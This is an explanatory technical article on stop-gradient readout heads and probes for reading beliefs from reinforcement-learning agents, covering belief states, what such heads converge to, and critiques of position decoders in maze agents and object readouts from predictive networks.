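# Reading an agent's beliefs with stop-gradient prediction heads, and what such readouts show

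## What a stop-gradient readout head is and what it estimates

A readout head is a small neural network that predicts a fact about an agent's surroundings from the internal activations of the agent's own network. For example, it might predict where an agent learning to navigate a maze is on the map. Researchers train the head alongside the agent and put a stop-gradient between the two. The stop-gradient passes the activations forward to the head unchanged but blocks the head's training signal from flowing back, so the head can learn from the agent without altering it. Researchers used such heads on maze agents in 2016 and have since applied the same idea, or close relatives of it, to game-playing systems and language-model agents.

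Most of these agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward. The agent outputs a choice of action, usually with an estimate of future reward, but not an estimate of where it is. A readout head takes the agent's internal activations, which are a long list of unlabelled numbers, and turns them into something a person can check, such as a probability for each square of the map. Whether these probabilities can be called the agent's belief depends on what the training pushes the head to output, which can be worked out with simple mathematics.

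### Partial observability and the belief state

An agent needs beliefs only when it cannot see everything that matters. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe a robot in a large office building. It sometimes overshoots when it turns, it sometimes mistakes a T-junction for an L-junction, and many of its corridors look alike, so the current sensor reading does not settle where it is. This condition is partial observability. The standard model of it, the partially observable Markov decision process, consists of

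- a set of states of the world, a set of actions and a set of observations;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′;
- an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to s′;
- a reward for each action in each state.

An agent that reacts only to its latest observation has to treat all places that look the same in the same way. To do better it needs memory, and the ideal memory is the belief state: the probability distribution over states of the world given everything the agent has observed and done. After an action a and an observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one:

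b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum shifts probability between states to account for the movement, the factor O gives more weight to states in which the observation is likely, and the denominator makes the result add up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the belief update with four cells in a row. The third cell is a goal that the agent recognises on arrival, and the other three look identical. A step east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. Suppose the agent is equally likely to start in any of the three plain cells, steps east, and does not see the goal. Its belief over the four cells becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After another step east, again without the goal, it becomes 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The second cell's probability fell because an agent there would probably have reached the goal. The belief changed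 even though the two observations were the same, so the current observation alone cannot replace it.

The belief state is a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the agent has it, further details of the past add no information about the current state. Kaelbling and colleagues also consider storing only the most probable state, but conclude that this is not enough in general. A lost robot may do best to read a sign or ask for directions, and it cannot weigh that option if it has no record of how uncertain it is.

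Exact updating requires known functions T and O and a manageable list of states, and a maze agent that receives pixels has neither. Instead, it has a recurrent network, typically an LSTM (long short-term memory) or a GRU (gated recurrent unit), which keeps a vector of numbers and updates it at every step using the new observation. *Neural Predictive Belief Representations* (Guo, Azar and colleagues, 2018) defines the history as the sequence of all past observations and actions, and uses the vector that a GRU computes from it as a surrogate for the belief. *Dynamics-Aligned Representation Learning under Induced Partial Observability* (2026) also describes LSTMs and GRUs as implicit belief-state estimators.

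The word "implicit" matters because training for reward puts pressure only on the agent's actions. Lambrechts (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, measured the statistical dependence between the correct belief and the hidden state of recurrent networks as they learned to estimate future reward. During training, this dependence grew for variables that mattered to optimal control and shrank for irrelevant ones. We should therefore expect the representation, meaning the activations of the agent's network at one moment, to hold a part of the belief that is useful for the task.

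What a head can read also depends on which activations it receives. An LSTM carries two vectors from step to step, a hidden state and a cell state. *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL* (2019) joins both before decoding a map, and the stated reason is that the decoder needs the full belief state. A head that receives only one of the vectors could miss information held in the other.

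### The training rule

θ denotes the agent's parameters, φ the head's parameters, h_θ the representation, and sg the stop-gradient. One round of training goes as follows.

1. The agent acts, and its network turns the history so far into h_θ.
2. The rewards give a reinforcement-learning loss L_RL(θ), whose gradient updates θ.
3. The simulator supplies the true answer, for instance the map square in which the agent stands. Only the head's loss uses this label.
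4. The head takes sg(h_θ), outputs a probability for each possible answer, and incurs a loss L_head(φ; sg(h_θ)), whose gradient updates φ.

Without the stop-gradient, the head's loss would have a gradient with respect to the agent's parameters θ, equal to ∂L_head/∂h · ∂h/∂θ. The stop-gradient operation sg returns its input on the forward pass and has zero derivative on the backward pass, so ∂L_head/∂θ = 0 however large the head's errors are. Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) trained position decoders for maze agents this way in *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*.

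In the same year, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) set out the general idea of a measuring instrument with trainable parameters. The word "probe" comes from this paper and now covers any small network trained to predict a fact from a representation, including readout heads. Alain and Bengio attached a linear classifier, softmax(Wh + b), to each layer of an image classifier and trained it to predict the image's class. They kept the probe's gradient out of the main network, either with TensorFlow's stop-gradient function or by managing the two sets of parameters separately. They compared the probes to thermometers, and in diagrams they marked the blocked gradient with the symbol for a diode, which lets current flow in only one direction.

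On ResNet-50, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, the probes' error fell almost continuously from 0.99 at the raw image to 0.31 at the last block. Later layers hold information about the class in a form that a linear classifier can use, though they cannot contain more of it than the image does. Alain and Bengio illustrate this difference in form with a photograph of a lion beside the hexadecimal dump of its file. Probes can also reveal a failure that doesn't show in the overall loss. A deliberately over-deep network of 128 layers, with a connection that bypassed the first half, trained successfully, but the probes showed that the bypassed half carried no useful signal.

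### Auxiliary losses and probes trained later

Like a readout head's loss, an ordinary auxiliary loss is computed from a label and the output of a small network on top of the representation, but it has no stop-gradient, because its purpose is to change the agent. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016) added extra objectives to make agents learn faster and reach higher scores. In *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions* (Zheng, Veeriah and colleagues, 2021), the reinforcement-learning loss updates the policy and representation modules, and the auxiliary loss updates its own prediction module and the representation module.

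In one set of experiments, they instead used the stop-gradient to block the reinforcement-learning loss, so that only the auxiliary predictions shaped the representation. Across 49 Atari games, these agents outperformed a baseline trained end to end on reward. Knowing that an architecture contains a stop-gradient is therefore of little use without knowing which signal it blocks.

Many agents have both a stop-gradient head and auxiliary losses that train the shared network. The maze agents of Mirowski and colleagues had a position decoder behind a stop-gradient, and most of them also had auxiliary losses for predicting depth or recognising places they had already visited. Those losses helped to build the representation that the decoder uses, so one cannot credit an accurate position readout from such an agent to reward alone.

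*SkyNet* (2026), a paper on planning in games with hidden information, gives some evidence that an auxiliary loss can put information into a representation that would otherwise lack it, which is the effect a stop-gradient is meant to prevent. Its auxiliary heads pass gradients into the agent. The paper then fits linear probes to the frozen networks to predict quantities including the total of the face-down cards and the total of the opponent's hidden cards. It scores the probes by R², the share of variance explained, which is negative when predictions are worse than always guessing the average. Of three representations, only one, from the network with auxiliary heads, scored above zero on both totals, and the baseline scored above zero on neither. The scores were modest, and for the true score advantage both networks did worse than guessing the average, with −0.334 for the network with auxiliary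 heads and −1.062 for the baseline. These results are thin evidence that the agent tracks hidden cards.

A probe can also be trained after the agent is frozen. It cannot change the agent either, and it is often faster to train. With a finished network, Alain and Bengio could process about 100 images a second through the model but 6,000 a second from activations saved to disk. However, such a probe covers only a single moment of training. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) avoids this limitation by training probes across layers and checkpoints. Its linear probes predicted an agent's current subgoal, which the training data never stated, from a frozen six-layer transformer. Accuracy jumped from 30% to about 50% roughly halfway up the network. It fell when the underlying model had trained beyond 100,000 steps, so a probe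 on the last checkpoint alone would have understated what the model had represented earlier.

A head trained alongside the agent gives a running record instead, but it always lags somewhat behind the agent, because every update to θ changes the representation and so moves the best φ. Alain and Bengio treat their probes as optimal at every moment, which is reasonable for a linear classifier with a single minimum but less so for a deep head on a fast-changing agent. The error caused by lag looks the same as error caused by information missing from the representation. A simple check is to freeze the agent at the end and continue training the head. If the head's loss keeps falling, part of the earlier error was due to lag.

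The other weakness is that the head learns only from situations the agent's policy leads it into, and a skilled maze agent seldom enters dead ends. Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, found that a classifier's outputs are good probability estimates only if the classes occur in the training data in their true proportions. If the agent spent nine tenths of its training in the east wing, the head's output is skewed toward the east wing. Reweighting the outputs can correct for a known change in proportions, but not for places the agent never visited, because the head has no training data from them.

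### How a head behind a stop-gradient can still affect the agent

The equation ∂L_head/∂θ = 0 rules out one kind of influence. Others remain possible and are easy to overlook because the code contains a stop-gradient.

Gradient clipping is the most technical way that a stop-gradient head can still affect the agent. To keep training stable, programmers often shrink the whole gradient when its length exceeds a limit. Suppose the limit is 1, the agent's gradient has length 1 and the head's has length 2.4. The agent's gradient would not change if it were clipped alone. If the program clips both together, their joint length is √(1² + 2.4²) = 2.6, so both are divided by 2.6 and the agent takes a step of 0.38 instead of 1. The step's direction stays the same, so the agent learns nothing about position from the head, but a badly fitting head slows the agent's learning. Clipping the two gradients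 separately prevents this. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) clipped each parameter's gradient using its own running statistics, so a head could not slow the agent this way. They were training OpenAI Five, a system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2.

If researchers train many agents, or save many checkpoints, and keep the one with the most accurate head, the accuracy they publish is the highest of many results. Mirowski and colleagues ran 64 experiments for each agent type and maze, and chose the agent with the highest reward for analysis. Selecting by reward is better practice, although reward and position accuracy seemed to be correlated in their mazes.

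A stop-gradient head can still influence the agent, most directly when its output is used in play. One head in OpenAI Five predicted how each hero, or player character, would rank within its team in total resources at the end of the game. It trained behind a stop-gradient, but Berner and colleagues explain that a hand-written script used its predictions to decide which heroes bought items shared by the team. The predictions therefore affected the games the agent trained on. They may even have helped make themselves true, since a hero predicted to rank last would pay for the shared items. OpenAI Five's head for predicting the probability of winning did pass gradients into the agent, with a very small weight and "for historical reasons".

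### What the head converges to

Suppose now that none of these routes is open and that the agent has stopped changing. Let s be the true state, P(s | h) the actual frequency of s among all the moments at which the representation equals h, and q(s | h) the head's output. The usual cross-entropy loss charges the head −log q(s | h) for the state that turns out to be true. Adding and subtracting log P(s | h) splits the average loss in two:

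E[−log q(s | h)] = E[−log P(s | h)] + E[log (P(s | h) / q(s | h))] = H(s | h) + E[KL(P ‖ q)]

The conditional entropy H(s | h) is the uncertainty about the state s that remains once the representation h is known, and the head cannot reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the head's distribution is from the true one. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the head outputs exactly P(s | h), and its minimum value is H(s | h).

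*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) gives this decomposition for probes on language models. Richard and Lippmann had proved long before that classifiers trained with squared error learn the same probabilities, given a large enough network and enough data. The logarithmic loss is strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the distribution the outcome is drawn from (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*).

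The ideal readout, P(s | h), is the average of the correct beliefs over all histories that lead to the same h, since the network computes h from the history. If the network gives the same activations only to histories that warrant the same belief, the readout equals the belief state. If it gives the same activations to a history that indicates the north wing and one that indicates the south wing, the readout averages the two beliefs. In either case, no readout's loss can fall below the uncertainty that remains given the whole history.

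However, activations are real numbers, and a network almost never maps two different histories to exactly the same vector. For language models, Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the representations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original sentence. By the same reasoning, a sufficiently powerful head could extract the full belief from nearly any recurrent agent, including one that has learned nothing.

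Real heads can compute only a limited range of functions, and *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) accounts for such limits. It fixes a family V of permitted predictors and defines the predictive V-entropy as the lowest expected log loss that any member of V can reach. This equals the ordinary conditional entropy when V includes every possible function, and enlarging V can never raise it. In the paper's example, an intercepted message in cipher carries a great deal of information about an enemy's plans, but a reader who cannot decrypt it can use none of that information. *Conditional probing* (2021) points out that training a probe by gradient descent approximates this lowest loss. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) states explicitly that the amount of usable information depends on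 the predictor as well as on the representation.

Researchers disagree about whether the head should be linear or more complex. Pimentel and colleagues would always use the best-performing probe, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate of the information present. Alain and Bengio used only linear probes. For agents, there is a practical argument for linear heads. In the maze agents of Mirowski and colleagues, the policy is itself a linear layer on top of the representation, so a linear head is limited in much the same way as the part of the agent that chooses the action. A deep head may extract information that this layer could not.

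### Two hallways

An ideal head outputs what an outside observer should believe given the agent's activations. This can differ from what the agent acts on, even in a very small example.

An agent is in either a left or a right hallway, with equal probability. Its representation holds a single bit that matches the true side 80% of the time, but its policy acts as if the bit were always right. During training, the agent is in the left hallway four out of five times when the bit reads "left", so the head learns to output 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right. Its average loss is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.50 nats. Without the bit, the best possible output is 0.5 for each side, with a loss of ln 2 = 0.69. A head that copied the agent's confidence and gave 0.99 to the side named by the bit would have an average loss of 0.93, higher than without the bit, so training pushes the head away from the agent's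 own certainty.

The difference matters for predicting behaviour. Suppose that walking to the exit is worth 1 in the hallway the agent takes itself to be in and −5 in the other, and that checking a sign first reduces the reward by 0.1 but shows which hallway it is in. At probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, walking at once is worth 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2 on average, while checking first is worth 0.9 if the agent then walks to the correct exit. An observer who took the readout for the agent's belief would expect it to check the sign, but the agent walks at once because it takes itself to be in the first hallway.

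The readout also doesn't show why the bit is wrong one time in five. The agent may have seen a reliable sign but have a faulty memory, in which case it should have been certain. Or the sign may have been unreliable, in which case 0.8 is the correct belief. The head outputs the same numbers in both cases, so distinguishing them requires calculating the correct belief from the full history.

The head's loss also depends on how the network stores the bit. If the network spreads it over two random-looking bits that are equal for "left" and different for "right", a linear head can't get its loss below 0.69, but a head with a hidden layer can reach 0.50 from the same activations.

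### Decodability, source and use

People who read a belief off an agent are usually asking one of three questions, and evidence that answers one may not answer the others.

A fact is **decodable** if a stated kind of probe predicts it from the representation better than a stated baseline. In the hallways, the fact is decodable by a head that reaches 0.50 against a baseline of 0.69. A poor score is harder to interpret, since the head may have been too simple, too slow or short of data.

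A head's accurate predictions may come from the head's own training or from the input, rather than from what the agent has learned. A head with many parameters can learn regularities of the world from its labels, and control tasks with random labels measure its capacity to do this. The input may also contain enough information to predict the fact. Alain and Bengio probed an untrained digit classifier and found that its random layers reduced the error from 8% to 2%. Pimentel and colleagues subtract what a simple control provides. For part-of-speech tags, they found that the language model BERT did better than word identity alone in only five of eleven languages. For a maze agent, the control might be a network given only the current camera image. If that network locates the agent as well as the head does, the readout is not evidence of memory.

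However good the head's score is, it can't show whether the agent uses the information the head reads. The policy in the hallway could have put zero weight on the bit and always turned left, and the head, trained on the same activations, would still output 0.8 and 0.2 at a loss of 0.50. Finding out whether the agent uses the bit requires an intervention, which edits the representation to see whether behaviour changes as the readout predicts.

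## Position decoders in maze-navigating agents

An agent can collect plenty of reward in a maze without representing where it is, for example by following walls. Mirowski and colleagues therefore trained position decoders to test whether their agents could locate themselves, rather than relying on reward as proof. Decoders of the same kind varied widely in accuracy across agents and mazes. In one maze, the agents that earned the most reward had less accurate decoders than a simpler agent.

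### The agents and the mazes

The agents move through three-dimensional mazes. At each step they receive a colour image of 84 × 84 pixels and choose one of eight actions, such as turning slightly or accelerating forward. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, and pieces of fruit along the way earn 1 or 2. After each goal the program moves the agent to a new random start, and the agent has to find the same goal again until time runs out. There are three main designs:

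- The feedforward agent passes each image through a convolutional network and chooses an action from the result. It has no memory.
- The LSTM agent adds one recurrent layer of 256 units.
- The navigation agents have two LSTMs, one above the other. The lower one receives the last reward along with the visual features. The agent's velocity and last action go directly to the upper one, which has 256 units and determines the action.

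The navigation agents in the decoding experiments also have auxiliary losses. Some of these losses are for predicting depth, from either the convolutional features or the upper LSTM. Others are for predicting loop closure, meaning whether the agent has returned to a place it visited earlier.

Two of the five mazes, Static 1 (5 × 10 squares) and Static 2 (9 × 15), keep the goal in one place throughout training. Random Goal 1 and Random Goal 2 are the same sizes, but the goal and fruit move at the start of every episode. The I-maze has a central corridor with two arms at each end, and the goal is hidden in an alcove in one of the four arms.

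Each of these mazes has a fixed layout. *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation* (2018) points out that researchers commonly trained and tested such agents on the same maps and varied only the start and the goal. Both the agent and its decoder could therefore memorize the layout of a particular maze.

### What the decoder reads

The decoder is a linear classifier with one output per square: 50 in the small mazes, 135 in the large ones and 77 in the I-maze. Its input is the hidden activations of the top LSTM, or the last visual features in the feedforward agent, and a stop-gradient keeps its training from changing either. It is trained on position labels that the agent never receives. For a small maze it has 256 × 50 = 12,800 weights.

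Mirowski and colleagues drew the decoder's output over the map at four moments of an episode in Random Goal 1. At first the probability covers many squares. As the agent moves and sees more of the maze, it narrows almost to a single square, the correct one. The entropy of the output, which measures how widely the probability is spread, jumps whenever the agent respawns and then falls again.

A belief state would behave this way, because a move to a random square makes the old estimate worthless. The pattern could also arise without memory. A random start may leave the agent facing a blank wall, and a decoder that had only the current image would also become more certain once the agent turned towards something distinctive. Plotting the same curve for the feedforward agent would help separate these explanations, but Mirowski and colleagues show it only for the navigation agent.

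### Accuracy by maze

The table gives the percentage of moments at which the decoder identified the correct square. Each score was measured across 100 test episodes on a single network, the one with the highest reward for its design and maze.

| Agent | Static 1 | Static 2 | Random Goal 1 | Random Goal 2 | I-maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 64.3 | 55.6 | 51.8 | 30.0 | 42.2 |
| LSTM | 88.6 | 80.4 | 51.1 | 33.4 | 87.8 |
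| Navigation, depth from visual features and loop closure | – | – | – | 51.0 | 68.5 |
| Navigation, depth from upper LSTM | 95.4 | 94.0 | 85.5 | 72.4 | 62.3 |
| Navigation, all three losses | 94.5 | 92.6 | 83.7 | 81.5 | 61.0 |
| Uniform guessing | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

The feedforward agent's 64.3% in Static 1 is the most useful number for interpreting the others because this agent has no memory, so its decoder can infer position only from the current image. Mirowski and colleagues suggest that the visual network had memorised positions in its weights, which is possible when the walls never change.

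In the same maze, the LSTM agent's decoder reached 88.6%, compared with 64.3% for the agent without memory. The 24-point difference is a rough measure of what memory adds, because the two agents take different routes and an agent that spends more time in distinctive places is easier to locate. A larger network trained directly on the images might also do better than 64.3%, in which case memory would account for less of the 24 points.

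In the Random Goal 1 maze, the LSTM agent got little benefit from its memory. Its position decoder scored 51.1% and it earned 66 points, compared with 51.8% and 64 points for the feedforward agent. The navigation agent with depth prediction had a decoder score of 85.5% and earned 91 points.

The navigation agent differs from the LSTM agent in more than depth prediction. It has a second LSTM and receives its own velocity, which can be summed over time to give the distance and direction travelled. Mirowski and colleagues used this same sum to produce the labels for loop closure. The depth loss also trains the layer that the decoder reads. They report no position accuracy for a navigation agent without auxiliary losses, so these results don't show how much each change contributed to the difference in position accuracy.

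### Chance levels and missing baselines

Every score in the table is far above uniform guessing, even the lowest, which is 30.0% against 0.7% for guessing. But uniform guessing is a weak baseline, since agents don't spend equal time in all squares. In a static maze every successful route ends at the same goal, so a decoder that always named the busiest square would score above 2% without reading any activations. Mirowski and colleagues don't report how often the agents visited each square.

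They also report no decoder trained on an untrained network, on random labels or on the lower LSTM. The untrained network is the most important of these missing controls for interpreting the high scores. Alain and Bengio had found that even random layers can make an image easier for a linear classifier to sort, so a random network that receives views of one fixed maze might also support a fairly accurate decoder. The feedforward agent partly fills this gap because it shows how well position can be decoded from a trained visual network without memory.

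A high score in these mazes is therefore evidence that a linear classifier can decode position from the top layer, in a maze that both the agent and the decoder had learned. Where the score is also well above the feedforward agent's, the current view probably does not fully explain it. Neither result shows that the agent could keep track of its position in an unfamiliar maze.

Later work gives reason to doubt that it could. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained recurrent agents to find food and water and avoid predators in arenas of 96 × 96 squares, with a new layout in every episode. In some agents, an extra head predicted the agent's position relative to its start, and the gradient from this head also trained the rest of the agent. The researchers then fitted linear decoders to recorded activations, training on the first 75% of each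 episode and testing on the rest. For agents trained with the position loss, the decoders beat a baseline built from the agent's average displacement, even for positions 50 to 100 steps in the past or future, but they performed at chance for agents trained without it.

The agents without the position loss still moved in much the same way, although they performed worse in large arenas. Simmons-Edler and colleagues conclude that reward alone did not lead the network to encode position, but their result shows only that a linear decoder could not find it. By contrast, Mirowski and colleagues obtained 88.6% from an LSTM agent trained on reward alone. The most obvious difference is that their agent had only one maze to recognise.

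The same difference may explain a claim in *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2025). According to this paper, earlier indoor-navigation studies could decode spatial cues from the memory of agents with simple contact sensors, but this did not extend to visual input. The agents in Static 1 had visual input and very accurate decoders, but they could recognise places they had seen many times.

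The choice of baseline would matter even more for a decoder that estimated the direction of a distant goal. In 2018, DeepMind researchers led by Piotr Mirowski used Google StreetView photographs to train agents to reach destinations that could be kilometres away. The network had separate pathways for general navigation and for knowledge of a particular city. A hypothetical decoder might estimate the direction of the goal from such an agent's activations with an average error of 60°, compared with 90° for random guessing.

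A decoder could do this well without any information about the goal. Suppose the city is round and the agent and the goal are at independent random points in it. In the triangle between the agent, the goal and the city centre, the angle at the centre averages 90°. The three angles add up to 180°, so the other two average 45° each. The angle at the agent is the error the decoder would make by always pointing to the centre. A decoder could therefore have an average error of 45° even if the agent represented only its own position and heading. Real street plans and routes would change this figure, but an error of 60° would be too large to show that the activations represent where the goal is.

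### The I-maze reversal

In four of the mazes, the navigation agents have both the most accurate decoders and the highest rewards. In the I-maze, the LSTM agent has the most accurate decoder, at 87.8%, but earns only 203 points per episode. The three navigation agents earn 251 to 269 points there, with decoder accuracies of 61.0% to 68.5%. After finding the goal once, they also return to it faster, taking 2.5 to 2.7 seconds on average, compared with 3.2 seconds for the LSTM agent and 9.0 for the feedforward agent.

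Mirowski and colleagues attribute the low decoding scores to the maze's symmetry. Apart from a few visual cues, the maze looks nearly the same when rotated by 180°. Going straight on and then turning left twice leads to the top-left arm from one direction and to the bottom-right arm from the other. An agent that reuses this route for both goals has less need to represent the exact square it is in.

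The evidence comes from t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional data on a plane so that similar points stay close together. The LSTM agent's activations formed four clusters, one for each goal location. Activations in the upper LSTM of a navigation agent formed only two main clusters, each combining two diagonally opposite goals.

The decoding scores are close to what we would expect from the maze's symmetry. Rotating the maze 180° swaps every square except the central one with a twin, so a decoder that could not tell twins apart would score about 50%. Identifying one of 77 squares takes log₂ 77 ≈ 6.3 bits, and choosing between twins takes only one of them. The upper LSTM might therefore represent almost everything about position except which end of the maze the agent is in. If so, when the decoder is wrong it should usually pick the correct square's twin, but the published accuracies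 don't show which squares it confused.

But symmetry can't be the whole explanation, because the LSTM agent learned in the same maze and its decoder reached 87.8%. The navigation agents must also distinguish the two ends somewhere in the network by the time they choose a direction, because they have to return to the correct arm.

The lower LSTM, which the decoder never reads, is an obvious candidate because it receives both the rewards and the visual features, so it could link the goal to the visual cues at one end. It might then pass on only a conclusion, such as that the goal is ahead and to the left, and the upper LSTM could act on this without representing which end is which. Mirowski and colleagues suggest that the additional LSTM supplies the critical information about the current goal. The LSTM agent has a single recurrent layer that has to do all of this, so the decoder reads the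 only layer with a memory.

The unread layer alone isn't a sufficient explanation either, because the navigation agents have the same two LSTMs in Static 1, where a decoder on the upper one reaches 95.4%. The I-maze's symmetry and the division of work between the layers probably both contribute. The lower LSTM can store which end is which, and the maze's symmetry allows the upper one to work without that information. This is a conjecture, particularly since the comparison depends on a single LSTM network that may not be typical.

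A decoder on the lower LSTM would test whether the low scores reflect the choice of layer. It should predict which end of the maze the agent is in, rather than the exact square, because the lower LSTM doesn't directly receive the velocity that would help it count squares. If the decoder were accurate, the choice of layer would explain the low scores. If it did no better than chance, there would be a stronger case that the network mostly doesn't distinguish the two ends. The t-SNE plots can't replace this test because they group activations by goal rather than by the agent's position. They also use the LSTM's cell state, whereas the decoder reads its hidden state.

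A decoder's score can also be low because it was measured too early in training, so it may not show what the agent's design can eventually represent. In Random Goal 2, the LSTM agent's decoder reached 33.4% after 120 million frames of training. After 240 million frames, it reached 64.1% according to the results table, or 66.5% according to the text, and the design's average reward rose from 57 to 90 points.

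A low score in these mazes means only that a linear decoder failed to recover the position reliably from the top layer at that stage of training. The agent may still have had the information. The navigation agents in the I-maze found the goal in all 100 test episodes and returned to it faster than the agent with the best decoder.

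## Predictive networks and a head that memorised object positions

A decoder that locates an agent in one fixed maze may succeed partly because the decoder itself has learned the maze. In 2018, Guo and colleagues trained heads to predict where objects were, first in an environment where the objects never moved and then in environments that placed them at random. The heads did far better with the fixed objects, and Guo and colleagues concluded that the heads had memorised the positions.

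The recurrent networks in these experiments learned only by predicting future observations, without reward, while a random policy chose the actions. Any fact that a head decodes from such a network is there because it helped with prediction, or because the architecture preserved it by default.

### Learning by prediction

Guo and colleagues compared three ways of training the network:

- In next-frame prediction, the network produces the next image, and the loss measures how far it is from the real one.
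- In contrastive predictive coding (CPC), the network has to tell true future observations from false ones.
- In action-conditioned CPC, the network has the same task but also receives the actions that the agent takes in the meantime.

van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced CPC as a way to avoid generating images. An image may contain thousands of bits, most of them detail that has little to do with the past. CPC therefore compresses each observation x into a shorter vector z, and a recurrent network summarises the past in a context vector c. For an observation k steps ahead, a matrix W_k turns the two vectors into a score:

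f_k(x, c) = exp(zᵀ W_k c)

The network receives N candidate observations. One is the true future and the others are random samples. The loss is the usual classification loss for picking the true one:

L = −E[log (f_k(x_true, c) / Σⱼ f_k(xⱼ, c))]

The true candidate is drawn from p(x | c) and the others from p(x). By Bayes' rule, the probability that candidate i is the true one is therefore proportional to p(xᵢ | c) / p(xᵢ). The loss is lowest when the score f_k is proportional to this ratio, so the network learns how much more likely an observation is after this particular past than in general.

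A network can do well at this task while keeping very little information. Van den Oord and colleagues show that the mutual information between context and future is at least ln N − L, where N is the number of candidates and L is the loss. With 21 candidates, this lower bound cannot exceed ln 21 ≈ 3.04 nats. Suppose every episode has its own wall colour and the false candidates come from other episodes. The colour alone then identifies the true frame, so the loss is close to zero and the network gets almost no training signal to remember where an object is. Guo, Avila Pires and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Latent-Predictive Representations for Multitask Reinforcement Learning*, explain CPC's weaker results on a set of 30 visually diverse tasks this way.

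How far ahead a network predicts also affects what it learns to represent. In speech experiments by van den Oord and colleagues, a linear probe identified the current speech sound 64.6% of the time when the network had been trained to predict 12 steps ahead. With training on only two steps, accuracy was 28.5%, barely better than the 27.6% from an untrained network. Neighbouring moments are so similar that a network can predict one from the other without representing anything more general. The same problem applies to next-frame prediction, since two successive views of a corridor are nearly identical.

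What a moving agent will see several steps ahead depends on its actions. Without those actions as input, the network can only learn to predict an average over all the turns a random policy might make. The action-conditioned version adds a second recurrent network that starts from the representation and receives only the coming actions. When those actions turn the agent around, this network can predict the view only if the representation contains information about what is behind the agent. Guo and colleagues found that CPC needed both multi-step prediction and action-conditioning to produce accurate belief representations in visually complex environments.

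### The head and its side input

The evaluation head is a network with two hidden layers, and no gradient passes from it into the recurrent network. The head can compute much more than the linear decoders that Mirowski and colleagues used.

The head also receives the agent's starting position, because a first-person agent cannot know its map coordinates. At best, it can track its movement since the start. If the representation encodes "three squares east of the start" and the start was column 2, the head can output column 5. Without the starting position, even a network that tracked its movements perfectly could score poorly.

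*Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022) deals with the same problem by giving its probe the agent's current coordinates. The probe predicts which squares of the maze contain walls, on a map drawn in global coordinates that the agent cannot observe. The current coordinates give the probe more information than the starting position would. Supplying them would make a test of the agent's location pointless, but it is reasonable for predicting walls.

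A side input also raises the score a head can reach without using the representation. On an open line, a random walker that has taken 100 steps is typically about 10 step lengths from where it began. A head given the starting position can therefore guess the current position fairly well even if the activations are noise. The right baseline for a position readout is a second head that receives the starting position and the elapsed time but no activations. For objects placed independently of the agent, the starting position carries no information about their locations, so the object results are easier to interpret.

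### Objects that never move

The four three-dimensional environments were a room and a maze with randomly placed objects, a terrain, and a fixed environment in which the objects never moved. In the fixed environment, the object-position loss was about 0.04 for all three training methods. It was about 0.48 in the room and 0.32 in the maze.

A score of 0.04 does not by itself show that the networks had learned where the objects were, because a head can reach such a score without using the representation. If a head with output softmax(Wh + b) predicts the position of an object that is always in the same one of 20 squares, training can set W to zero and raise the entry of b for that square. The loss then approaches zero whatever h contains. In the terms used earlier, the remaining uncertainty H(s | h) is zero for every representation, because s never varies.

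The three methods had similar scores, which fits this explanation. They train networks in very different ways, so the scores would probably have varied somewhat if the readout had depended on what the networks had learned.

If the object is instead equally likely to be in any of the 20 squares, a head that learns nothing from the activations has a loss of at least ln 20 ≈ 3.00 nats. A head can do better only if the representation carries information about the current episode's placement. More generally, a trained head cannot test whether an agent represents a fact that is constant across the training episodes. A stop-gradient doesn't help, because it keeps the head's labels from influencing the agent but doesn't prevent the head from memorising them.

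The easiest way to check whether the head has memorised a constant fact is to train an identical head on zeros instead of the activations. If its loss is still 0.04, the representation contributed nothing. Random-label controls are a related precaution.

A head can also mostly memorise a fact that varies a little. Suppose training uses eight object layouts, each with its own wallpaper. The representation needs only three bits, enough to identify the wallpaper the agent has seen, and the head can supply the complete layout from its weights. The head would then give positions for objects the agent had never seen. Testing on new layouts would reveal this, but testing on new episodes with the same eight layouts would not.

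The rule applies to the particular fact that the head predicts, so some readouts can still be useful in a fixed environment. Gornet and Thomson (2023), in *Automated construction of cognitive maps with visual predictive coding*, trained a next-image predictor in a single Minecraft world of 40 × 65 units, with a cave, a forest and a river crossed by a bridge. A separate network then predicted the agent's position with low error from the predictor's internal activations. The agent's position changes constantly, so this tests whether the activations distinguish places.

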